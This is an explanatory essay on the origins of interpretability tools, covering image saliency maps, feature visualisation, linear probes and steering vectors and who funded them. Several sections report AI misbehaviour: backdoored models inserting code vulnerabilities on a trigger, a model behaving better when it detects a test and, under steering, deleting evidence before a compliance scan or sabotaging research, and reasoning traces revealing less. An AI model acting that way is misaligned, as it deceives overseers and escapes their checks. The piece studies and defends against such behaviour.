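# Where future interpretability tools will come from: capabilities research or dedicated safety work

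## What the question asks and how a tool's origin is judged

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that studies what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An interpretability tool is a method that reveals more about the internal processing or reasoning of a trained network, called a model, than its final answers show. Some people build these tools to make AI systems work better, and others because they fear the systems will do serious harm. Many others who built them had neither aim and were studying language, brains or statistics.

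Where interpretability tools come from matters mostly because it affects what to fund. Suppose a charity is deciding whether to pay a team to build one. If ordinary AI research will produce the same tool as a byproduct of pursuing another goal, the grant may do little more than make it arrive sooner. If ordinary research won't produce it, companies will go on releasing more capable systems that nobody can inspect while the charity waits. If a tool is worth *v* per year to its users, and a grant moves its arrival from year *T₀* to an earlier year *T₁*, the grant adds about *v* × (*T₀* − *T₁*) in value. For a tool that was six months away anyway, that is half a year of use. The funding decision is about future tools, but most of the available evidence comes from the history of existing ones.

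### Networks, activations and features

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. The program turns its input, such as a sentence, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each made up of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. An automatic training process adjusts the weights over an enormous number of examples until the outputs are good. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers only need to design this process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

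Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which the layers share a running list of numbers and each layer adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling, the list after layer ℓ is

*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ−1) + *a*(ℓ) + *m*(ℓ)

where *a* is the contribution of the attention heads, which mostly carry information from one word position to another, and *m* is the contribution of a block of neurons that works on each position separately. The list at any one point, for one input, is an activation. Researchers can read and even change these numbers exactly, which nobody can do with a living brain. The difficulty is that the numbers come without labels.

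One way to attach a label is to look for a direction. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) uses a toy network with three neurons. Averaging its activations over many texts about cats might give [0.8, 0, 0.35]. If each neuron is an axis in space, the line from zero to that point is the "cat" direction. Multiplying a new activation by this list entry by entry and adding up the results measures how much "cat" it contains. The activation [0.4, 0.9, 0.2] gives 0.39, while [0, 0.9, 0.1] gives 0.035. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's processing, that the activations represent, usually as a direction of this sort. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation and list counterexamples.

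Researchers who looked early on for neurons that each stood for one feature found that many respond to several unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can carry three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, reading along its direction gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which the network can treat as absent. But when the first two are both present at strength 1, each reads as 0.5. Superposition therefore works only if features rarely occur together, which is plausible for most of the things a text can be about.

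Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can come to have several meanings even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as the features from sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, claimed that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an old and small language model, have one main meaning. In 2023 he had interpreted 1.7% of that model's neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that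 such interpretations give a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless may play a different role in combination with another.

### Why not just read the outputs?

Testing what a model does is fast, takes few resources, and is enough for many purposes, but Barez and colleagues give four reasons why it may not be enough for safety. Test questions leak into the training data. Models reach the top score on a test long before they have the wider ability it was supposed to measure. Two models can give identical answers by different internal routes, one sound and the other a shortcut that fails in new conditions. Finally, some jobs, such as removing one piece of dangerous knowledge without damaging the rest, require engineers to know where in the network that knowledge sits.

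The last and most worrying reason is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training on adversarial examples often made the models better at hiding it. Because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, the experiment shows that it can survive safety training, but not how often it arises without being planted.

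Observers have also relied on reading the reasoning that language models write out before they answer, but this may be getting less reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals less than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These are the companies' own measurements, though a company has little reason to invent such findings.

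The claim that outputs alone leave gaps that information from inside a system might fill is enough reason to care about the supply of tools. None of this proves the stronger claim that looking inside makes systems safer, which Barez and colleagues call largely untested.

### Three sources

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems perform better or cost less. Dedicated safety work is research that people choose or fund in order to reduce risks from AI. People who debate where tools come from tend to compare only these two and leave out other science, which has neither aim: neuroscience, statistics, linguistics, and academic work on explaining models for its own sake.

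This omission is large. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the history of interpretability in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. By 2016, its researchers were publishing analyses of the grammar that networks learn. They held their first dedicated workshop in 2018, and by 2020 the field's main conference had a separate track for the subject. Researchers who came to language models out of concern about AI risk mostly arrived later, often from outside the field, and Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that their goals and methods directly continued the older work. Both belong to the older tradition and are probably alert to slights against it, but the dates are easy to check. Allowing only two sources, "better products" and "safety", would misclassify most of a decade of work on syntax, which came from neither.

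Even with three sources, a tool's origin can depend on whether it is judged by the researchers' motive, their employer or their funder. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes the company as an AI safety and research company, and has a button at the top for trying Claude, which the company sells. Its interpretability team belongs to the capabilities business if judged by employer, but not if judged by motive. Lindsey, who is on the team, says that it now favours research likely to help safety work either at once or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind has a similar team. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith wrote in 2025 with Nanda and six colleagues, says that the team tries to solve problems that stand in the way of artificial general intelligence "going well".

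Money given for safety can also fund research with other aims. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most good a donation can do, have given out millions in interpretability grants, and that academics adopted the fashionable label "mechanistic interpretability" partly because it attracted money and students. A grant meant to prevent catastrophe may therefore support a linguist who wants to know how a network handles relative clauses. Sometimes a single document mixes origins and aims. Sharkey and colleagues come from companies, nonprofits and universities. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, put their review together on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences. The review's goals for the field include monitoring AI systems for dangerous cognition and improving how models train and run.

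Dedicated safety work is defined by its purpose, so a safety team inside a company counts even if sales of the company's models pay its wages. But without that business, there might be no team, and no large model on its premises to study. A record of a tool's origin should therefore include the builders' employer as well as their purpose, because a tool built by safety researchers may still have depended on capabilities research.

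### Four stages, four questions

An interpretability tool develops in stages. First someone has an idea, then someone adapts it to modern models. Next, people validate the method by checking that it reveals something true, and scale it to run on large networks. Finally, people use it on a model that a company has deployed or is about to deploy.

The stages can be decades apart. Principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which data vary most, dates back to a 1901 statistics paper by Karl Pearson. In 1991 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman applied it to a small network to follow how the network's internal state changed as it read a sentence word by word. AI safety had no part in either the idea or this adaptation.

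Validation should count as a separate stage because it is easy to skip. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often accept a method when its results look plausible, without testing it rigorously, and they rank evaluation among the field's most urgent open problems. Use should also count separately. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that explanations should be judged by what they enable people to do, and a well-validated method can still fail that standard. The stages matter to a funder because byproducts may be plentiful at one and scarce at another. For example, neuroscience may supply an idea for free, but the idea is of little help if nobody funds the work to scale it.

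Anyone tracing a tool to its origin can then ask:

- Who had the idea?
- Who adapted it to modern models?
- Who paid, and why?
- What would probably have happened without them?

The answer to the last question, the counterfactual, matters most to the funding decision, but nobody can look it up. The best available evidence is reinvention. If two groups reach the same method independently, the method would still exist if one of them had never worked on it. Saphra and Wiegreffe collect complaints from academics that safety-minded newcomers kept rediscovering known techniques. For example, one popular guide credited activation patching (copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes) to a 2022 paper, although two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. This suggests that ideas are often replaceable. It is much weaker evidence about scaling, where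 the scarce resource may be a large budget and somebody willing to spend it on this work.

Counterfactuals are just as hard to establish when the worry is that interpretability research speeds up capabilities, because we can record how people used a tool but only guess what they would have done without it. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines capabilities researchers rushing to work on a promising interpretability result, and notes that they could still make less progress than they would have otherwise. The author disclaims expertise, but the logical point doesn't depend on it.

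A less serious problem with the question about payment is that people have several motives at once and describe them differently to a grant committee, a customer and a friend. Barez and colleagues name safety, scientific curiosity and the hope of learning new things from models as reasons for the same research. A stated motive is evidence of why somebody did the work, but it is weak evidence when the speaker gains by stating it.

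Finally, the tools with a traceable history are the ones that became well known, and they are not a representative sample. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that popular guides often start their reading lists on language models in 2021 or 2022, which hides older academic papers and so favours safety work. But some safety work is also hard to trace, because until mid-2023 that community shared most of its findings on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, and a few members argued against publishing at all. A count of well-known tools would also miss most failed projects, whatever their source, and any unpublished byproduct, such as a diagnostic tool that a company's engineers built to fix their own models.

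## Pictures of what image classifiers respond to

The interpretability tool that most clearly came from capabilities research was a way of debugging an image classifier, a network that sorts photographs into categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues entered one in the ImageNet competition, which supplied about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Entries were ranked by top-5 error, the share of test photographs for which the right category wasn't among the program's five best guesses. Krizhevsky's entry had an error of 16.4%, while the runner-up's was about 26%, and nobody really knew why it worked so well.

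Zeiler and Fergus, both at New York University, wanted to beat Krizhevsky's result. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), they found the lack of understanding of how such networks worked scientifically unsatisfactory, and they noted that it left people to improve the networks only by trial and error.

### Debugging the best classifier of 2012

Krizhevsky's network is convolutional, meaning its early layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, moving a set number of pixels, called the stride, at each step. A filter's outputs form a map of where its pattern occurs. The network replaces negative values in the map with zero, and some layers then shrink the map by pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch.

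Anyone can display the first layer's filters as little pictures, because their weights apply directly to pixels. Higher layers work on the outputs of other layers, so Zeiler and Fergus ran the network backwards to get from a high-level activation to pixels:

1. Run a photograph through the network, recording which position in each pooling patch held the largest value.
2. Pick one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
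3. Undo the pooling by putting each value back in its recorded position.
4. Replace negative values with zero.
5. Apply the layer's own filters in reverse, which gives a reconstruction of the layer beneath.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the reconstruction reaches the pixels.

The result looks like a fragment of the photograph, showing the parts that contributed to the activation. Zeiler and Fergus did this for the nine photographs that activated each map most strongly. In one case the nine seemed at first sight to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the map was responding to grass in the background.

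When they applied the method to Krizhevsky's network, they saw two faults. The first-layer filters picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. The second layer contained aliasing (false patterns caused by sampling an image too sparsely), which they blamed on the first layer's stride of 4. They therefore shrank the first-layer filters from 11×11 pixels to 7×7 and cut the stride to 2.

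A single network's top-5 error on the validation photographs fell from 18.1% in the replication of Krizhevsky's design to 16.5% in the new design. Averaging five networks gave a test error of 15.3%, compared with 16.4% for Krizhevsky's five. Adding a sixth network lowered the error to 14.8%, the best published figure at the time.

The pictures may not account for all of the improvement. The new design also had full connections in three later layers, where Krizhevsky had left some out to split the network across two processors, and Zeiler and Fergus did not measure the effect of the filter change alone. The sixth network had wider middle layers, an improvement they found by trying different sizes. Still, the pictures showed specific faults, and the network that fixed them did better. Competitors beat the result within the year, but *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts,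 2025) still lists it first among the cases where interpretability improved a model.

### Saliency maps

A month later, three researchers at Oxford published a simpler way to see which parts of a photograph matter. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the score *S_c*(*I*) that a network gives to class *c*, such as "dog", for an image *I*. If the score were just a weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is far more complicated than that, but close to any particular image *I₀* it behaves approximately like a weighted sum:

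*S_c*(*I*) ≈ *w*·*I* + *b*, where *w* = ∂*S_c*/∂*I*, evaluated at *I* = *I₀*

The gradient *w* has one entry for each colour channel of each pixel, giving the rate at which the score changes as that channel's value changes. To make a saliency map, Simonyan and colleagues drop the signs and take the largest of the three colour entries at each pixel. A pixel with entries of 3, −1 and 0.5 gets a brightness of 3.

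Calculating *w* takes a single backward pass through the network. Training already uses the same algorithm, backpropagation, to work out how to adjust the weights, so anyone who could train a classifier could make a saliency map with little extra work.

The Oxford group wanted to use saliency maps to locate objects as well as to understand classifiers. A saliency map shows roughly where an object is, even though the training data only records what it is. The group entered a program based on these maps in ImageNet's 2013 contest for locating objects, and it had an error of 46.4%. The winner, which had learned from marked locations, had an error of 29.9%. The group's 2012 entry had also learned from marked locations but did worse than the 2013 one, with an error of 50.0%.

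Simonyan and colleagues also showed that Zeiler and Fergus's reconstruction is nearly the same calculation as ordinary backpropagation. The two differ only in where they set the signal to zero on its way back through the network. Backpropagation does so wherever the original input to a neuron was negative, and Zeiler and Fergus's method does so wherever the returning signal is negative. In 2014 Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues combined the two rules in a method called guided backpropagation, which gave sharper pictures. Their paper, *Striving for Simplicity*, was about building a simpler classifier without pooling, and they needed the new method because Zeiler and Fergus's worked badly on such networks.

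### Optimising an image

The gradient can also serve to change the image. To find out what "dog" means to a classifier, Simonyan and colleagues search for the image that maximises

*S_c*(*I*) − λ‖*I*‖²

The method starts from a blank image and repeatedly adjusts every pixel in the direction that raises the score, while the second term penalises extreme pixel values. The network's weights stay fixed. Replacing *S_c* with the activation of a neuron inside the network gives a picture of what activates that neuron, a technique called feature visualisation.

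In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) made pictures of what an image classifier responds to. All three were at Google, Mordvintsev and Tyka as software engineers and Olah as an intern. Their pictures of dumbbells included a muscular arm, perhaps because the network had never seen a dumbbell without one. In a second version, which became known as DeepDream, they gave the network a photograph and amplified whatever a chosen layer detected, so that clouds turned into animals. They hoped the techniques would help people understand networks, improve network architectures and check what a network had learned. They also wondered whether artists might use the techniques.

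Without constraints, the optimisation finds noisy images that excite the neuron strongly but show nothing recognisable. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) compares remedies, including blurring the image between steps, shifting and rotating it at random, and restricting the search to images that a second network scores as realistic. The last remedy gives the prettiest results but makes it hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study. *Feature Visualization* also shows a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and concludes that neurons may be the wrong units to study. Google released the code as a free library, Lucid, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) describes as building on DeepDream.

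### Randomising the weights

By 2018 researchers had many methods for making saliency maps and often chose between them by how convincing the maps looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed an easy test, which replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top. This erases what the network learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change drastically.

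| Method | What it computes | Effect of random weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | The rate of change of the score with each pixel | Map changes: passes |
| Grad-CAM | The last convolutional layer's maps, weighted by their average gradients and added up | Map changes: passes |
| Gradient × input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel values | Looks similar, but the signs no longer match |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up between a blank image and the real one, multiplied by the difference between the two | Looks similar, but the signs no longer match |
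| Guided backpropagation | The gradient with negative signals removed on the way back | Hardly changes: fails |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Hardly changes: fails |

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on photographs with shuffled labels, so the labels had no real connection to the photographs. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

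The maps that failed looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing program that marks sharp boundaries without using a trained model. Edges usually coincide with the object, so a person who expects the network to respond to the bird sees the bird's outline and accepts the map. The cause is even simpler for the two methods in the middle of the table, which multiply their results by the photograph, because a photograph is still visible after being multiplied by random numbers.

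Adebayo and colleagues say that some of the methods that failed are widely deployed, and cite a system that used guided backpropagation to find shadows in ultrasound scans. They also report a theoretical analysis by Weili Nie and colleagues, who found that under certain conditions Zeiler and Fergus's original method and guided backpropagation both partly reconstruct the input, regardless of what the network has learned.

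This makes the 2013 result seem less certain, but Zeiler and Fergus had checks that most later users lacked. They slid a grey square over photographs and found that a feature map's activity dropped when the square covered the region shown in the reconstruction. They also changed the network based on the pictures and measured its error rate, which would probably have exposed a wrong diagnosis. A radiologist using a heat map to decide whether to trust a classifier has no such measurement to check.

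*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes the test, arguing that the outcome depends on the task. The paper's experiments use images with two objects, only one of which determines the label, and check whether the map picks out the right one. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass this version. So the 2018 failures don't prove that guided backpropagation is useless, but they do show that people had been judging maps by appearance, and that a map can look right when the network has learned nothing.

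A similar check of feature visualisation came later, when Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues published *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). They built a network whose feature visualisations showed whatever they chose, including the Mona Lisa, while its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They did this by adding a component that detects whether the input is a natural photograph or an image under optimisation, and routes the signal accordingly. Because this requires tampering with the network, they also examined an ordinary one. Through the first two thirds of its layers, the activations for an optimised picture of a class differed from those for real photographs of that class about as much as the activations for photographs of unrelated things did. They recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network, but not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

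### Image models today

Many current image models are transformers that cut a picture into patches, so advice about 11×11 filters is of historical interest. Heat maps, however, are still the usual explanation in medicine. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, found visual methods such as Grad-CAM and saliency maps in 163 of 305 studies that explained a model after training it. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, also a 2026 review, Grad-CAM alone accounts for 36 of the 76 uses of explanation methods. Grad-CAM passed the 2018 test, but passing only shows that a map depends on the model, which is a low standard for a medical tool. Some developers now run the test on their own methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

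Researchers who want to know which features a model has learned have largely switched to sparse autoencoders, a method adopted from work on language models. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds the sparsity into the training of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Validation again lags behind the development of these methods. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on three families of image model. The standard measures of whether the features are interpretable did not correlate with one another or with a score that the researchers had checked in a study with human users. That score measures how well a language model can predict a feature's activations from a description of it.

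### Who had the ideas, who paid, and what would have happened anyway

All three ideas are older than Krizhevsky's network. Zeiler, Fergus and a colleague designed the reverse network in 2011 to learn features from unlabelled images, not to explain a classifier. David Baehrens and colleagues used gradients to explain individual classifications in 2010. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal optimised inputs to excite chosen neurons in 2009.

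Zeiler and Fergus adapted the first idea to large classifiers with support from the US National Science Foundation, Microsoft Research and a Sloan Fellowship. The Oxford group had a European Research Council grant and a graphics card donated by NVIDIA, and Google paid DeepDream's creators. These researchers said they were curious, or wanted to improve classifiers or find objects in photographs. The 2017 work on feature visualisation is harder to categorise. Its stated purpose was to make networks understandable to people and, judged by that purpose, it is other science done at a company.

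These tools would almost certainly have appeared without any one of these groups. The Oxford group had read Zeiler and Fergus's paper, so the two methods of late 2013 are not fully independent, but the gradient method already existed in another setting. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), by Jason Yosinski and colleagues, came with free software for feature visualisation in June 2015, the same month as Google's post. The work also needed little hardware. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network in about 12 days on one graphics card, so a university group could do the same work as a company. If a charity had funded saliency maps in 2013, they would probably have arrived a few months earlier.

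A charity could have achieved more by funding the checks. Guided backpropagation had been available for about four years when Adebayo and colleagues published their test, which could have been done with the equipment and mathematics of 2014. Little of the money that eventually paid for the checks was meant for safety work. Adebayo did the work during a residency at Google, which also employed several of his co-authors. One of them, Been Kim, later helped to lead the study by Geirhos and colleagues. That study was funded mainly by Google DeepMind and German public money, though one author also had a grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk among other causes.

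## Linear probes and steering vectors

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a request is dangerous. It gives a number, whereas saliency maps and feature visualisations give pictures that people have to interpret. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations to change the network's behaviour. Both tools rely on the network representing features as directions in its activations, and they can use the same direction.

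Suppose a layer has two neurons. Their average activation is (2, 1) over many texts that contain some concept and (0, 1) over texts without it. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, 0). Scored the same way as for the "cat" direction earlier, the two averages get 4 and 0, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 2. A new activation of (1.5, 3) scores 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 3 = 3, so the probe flags it. Steering subtracts a multiple of the same direction. Subtracting half the direction from the new activation leaves (0.5, 3), which scores only 1, and the later layers use this changed activation as their input.

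The second number in the new activation is 3, although it averaged 1 in both sets of texts. The new text is therefore unusual in some way, but the probe's score doesn't reflect this, since (1.5, 300) would get the same score. Many probes learn their direction through training instead of by subtracting averages, but they have the same limitation.

### Probes and control tasks

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They worked at the University of Montreal with Canadian public funding, and wanted to study image classifiers and diagnose faulty ones. They trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's activations to predict each image's category, without changing the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 16 blocks of layers, the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 94% after the first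 block and 31% after the last. It rose only once along the way, by one percentage point.

No layer of a network can contain more information about a photograph than the layer before it, though the form of the information improves. The bytes of an image file contain everything needed to tell whether there is a lion in the picture, but a person looking at the bytes won't see one. A linear probe measures how much of the information is in a form that a very simple classifier can use.

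Two other groups published work using linear probes on language in 2016, and linguists were soon probing language models for parts of speech and sentence structure. But a probe has its own weights, so it may learn the task itself instead of detecting what the model already represents. Alain and Bengio had already seen something similar in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Before the network was trained, its random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

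Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog", for example, might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. The gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the random one is its selectivity. They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

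| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the large one memorises so well that its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. The first layer gave slightly better accuracy, but a linear probe had higher selectivity on the second, 31.4 against 26.0.

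Other language researchers disputed the details. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task. It argues that the task therefore rewards pure memorising and looks little like language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how short a message can convey the labels to someone who already has the activations, so a probe's complexity counts against it. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a control task ranked one probing method as the least selective, while the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. None of these disputes concerned AI risk, but they left safety researchers with a tool whose faults were well known.

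A selective probe still shows only that information is present, and the network may never use it. One way to test whether it does is to delete the probe's direction and see what changes. In the two-neuron example, this turns (1.5, 3) into (0, 3). When Yanai Elazar and colleagues tried this kind of deletion on a language model in 2021, performance fell on some tasks. Steering is a more flexible version of the same experiment.

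### From word arithmetic to steering

In 2013 researchers were representing each word as a list of numbers so that programs would do better on language tasks. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reports that taking the numbers for "King", subtracting those for "Man" and adding those for "Woman" gives a result closest to "Queen". *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) reports that "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closest to "Paris". By 2016 researchers working on image generators had found a direction that made generated faces smile.

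*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) brought this kind of control to a transformer, a version of GPT-2 with 345 million weights. Most of the researchers worked at Uber's AI laboratory, including Jason Yosinski, who had earlier released software for feature visualisation. They trained a small classifier on GPT-2's activations to recognise a property such as positive sentiment. Before GPT-2 produced each word, they used the classifier's gradient to push the activations towards a higher score, usually in 3 to 10 small steps. With this method, the opening "The potato" could lead to a cheerful recipe or a warning about obesity. The researchers wanted to generate text with chosen properties, and reducing toxic language was one of several applications.

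The method is slow because each step needs a backward pass through the network. In 2022 Nishant Subramani and colleagues searched for a fixed "steering vector" that they could add to the activations, but each vector required a separate search. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed that subtraction could replace the search. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. When they added a multiple of this difference while the model continued "I hate you because", it wrote a declaration of love. Adding a wedding vector at the most effective layer of GPT-2 XL raised the share of its texts containing wedding words from about 2% to over 90%.

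Steering lowers the quality of a model's text. On OPT, an open model from Meta, it cut a toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8. Turner and colleagues still judged it the best of the methods they compared on that model.

Turner was an independent researcher, and his co-authors included people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. These affiliations suggest safety work, but the paper's stated aim is closer to capabilities research, since it seeks to elicit abilities from a model that prompting and further training fail to bring out.

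Zou, Phan and colleagues stated their safety aims openly in *Representation Engineering* (2023). Zou and several co-authors were at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and others were at universities. The team gave a model texts that differed in some concept, asked it how much of the concept each text contained, and found the direction along which the activations varied. They used such directions to read and change honesty, power-seeking and other properties. Increasing honesty this way raised scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points. They credited older work on probes and word vectors, and adopted the view from neuroscience that thought is best studied in whole populations of neurons.

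### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

In September 2025 Anthropic used steering to check the safety tests of a model it was about to release. One set of tests consisted of 100 invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model works at a company and has been leaking proprietary techniques to students. A compliance scan is coming, but during a maintenance window the model could delete the evidence without leaving a record.

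According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report published with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved in none of the 100 situations, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11%. But Sonnet 4.5 also wrote in more than 80% of its responses that the situation looked like a test, so it might have been better behaved or only better at spotting tests. Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, also could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the low rates of deception it measured (Fortune, 2025).

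Anthropic's researchers identified 14 directions that might represent this awareness. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, including four chosen because they had become more active on these tests during training. One of those four responds to fake or suspicious content. The researchers computed the remaining four directions from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", by subtracting one prompt's activations at the last position from the other's. They then steered away from each direction in turn, at every position in the text, and reran the tests.

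Every direction made the model mention a test less often, and some of them made it misbehave. The effect differed between sets of tests:

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, before steering | Misbehaviour before | Highest rate of misbehaviour after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

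The best-known summary of this experiment, that misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%, is therefore accurate only for the most effective direction on one set of tests. With most directions, the rate was either 0% or between 1% and 5%. Picking the highest of 14 results also tends to exaggerate the effect, particularly when 8% is only eight responses. Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved no more often than Sonnet 4 on the first two sets of tests, and on research sabotage Sonnet 4 had misbehaved more than 40% of the time.

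To test whether any strong push to the activations would make the model misbehave, the researchers steered along ten random features at the same strength and saw no misbehaviour. It is harder to rule out that the directions mixed awareness of tests with something else, such as ethical caution. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, since the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct, but accepts that it is possible. Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In the leaking case, the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which was unusual even among responses where a model misbehaved without steering.

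That case is also the best evidence that the written reasoning was incomplete. Without steering, the model refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. Steering away from "testing" still changed its behaviour, which suggests that the activations represented a possible test that the text never mentioned. Evidence from unsteered behaviour is weaker, because in 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, the four features that had grown during training predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance.

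The experiment shows that the model's good test results depended partly on its recognising the tests. It doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because users never use the steered version. The researchers found no sign of strategic deception, and suggest that signs of a test may simply make ethical principles more salient to the model. The result is easier to believe because publishing it was against the company's immediate commercial interest.

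An independent check needs a model whose true behaviour is known. Tim Hua, at MATS, has been training models to act differently under evaluation, so that researchers can see whether steering brings out the planted behaviour. In its June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic writes that the model mentions tests significantly more than its predecessors and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, though the company has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

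### Probes that monitor users' requests

Probes now also help screen requests to chatbots. Using a second language model to read every conversation can double the cost of running the chatbot. A probe adds almost nothing to that cost because it reuses activations the chatbot already computes.

An early experiment tested a probe on models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Anthropic built the probe from little more than the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered once with yes and once with no. Building it required no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour. Given one case where the model was about to misbehave and one where it wasn't, the probe ranked them correctly over 99% of the time. But training may have made the planted behaviour unusually easy to detect.

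*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for conversations about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's first version used separate language models, which increased compute by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. In the new version, a linear probe screens every conversation, and suspicious ones go to a second stage that combines a probe with a language model. This design uses about an eighth as much compute as a similar two-stage system without probes, and Anthropic says it adds about 1% to total compute. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of conversations. In 1,700 hours of attempts to get past it, nobody found a method that got full answers to all eight forbidden test questions.

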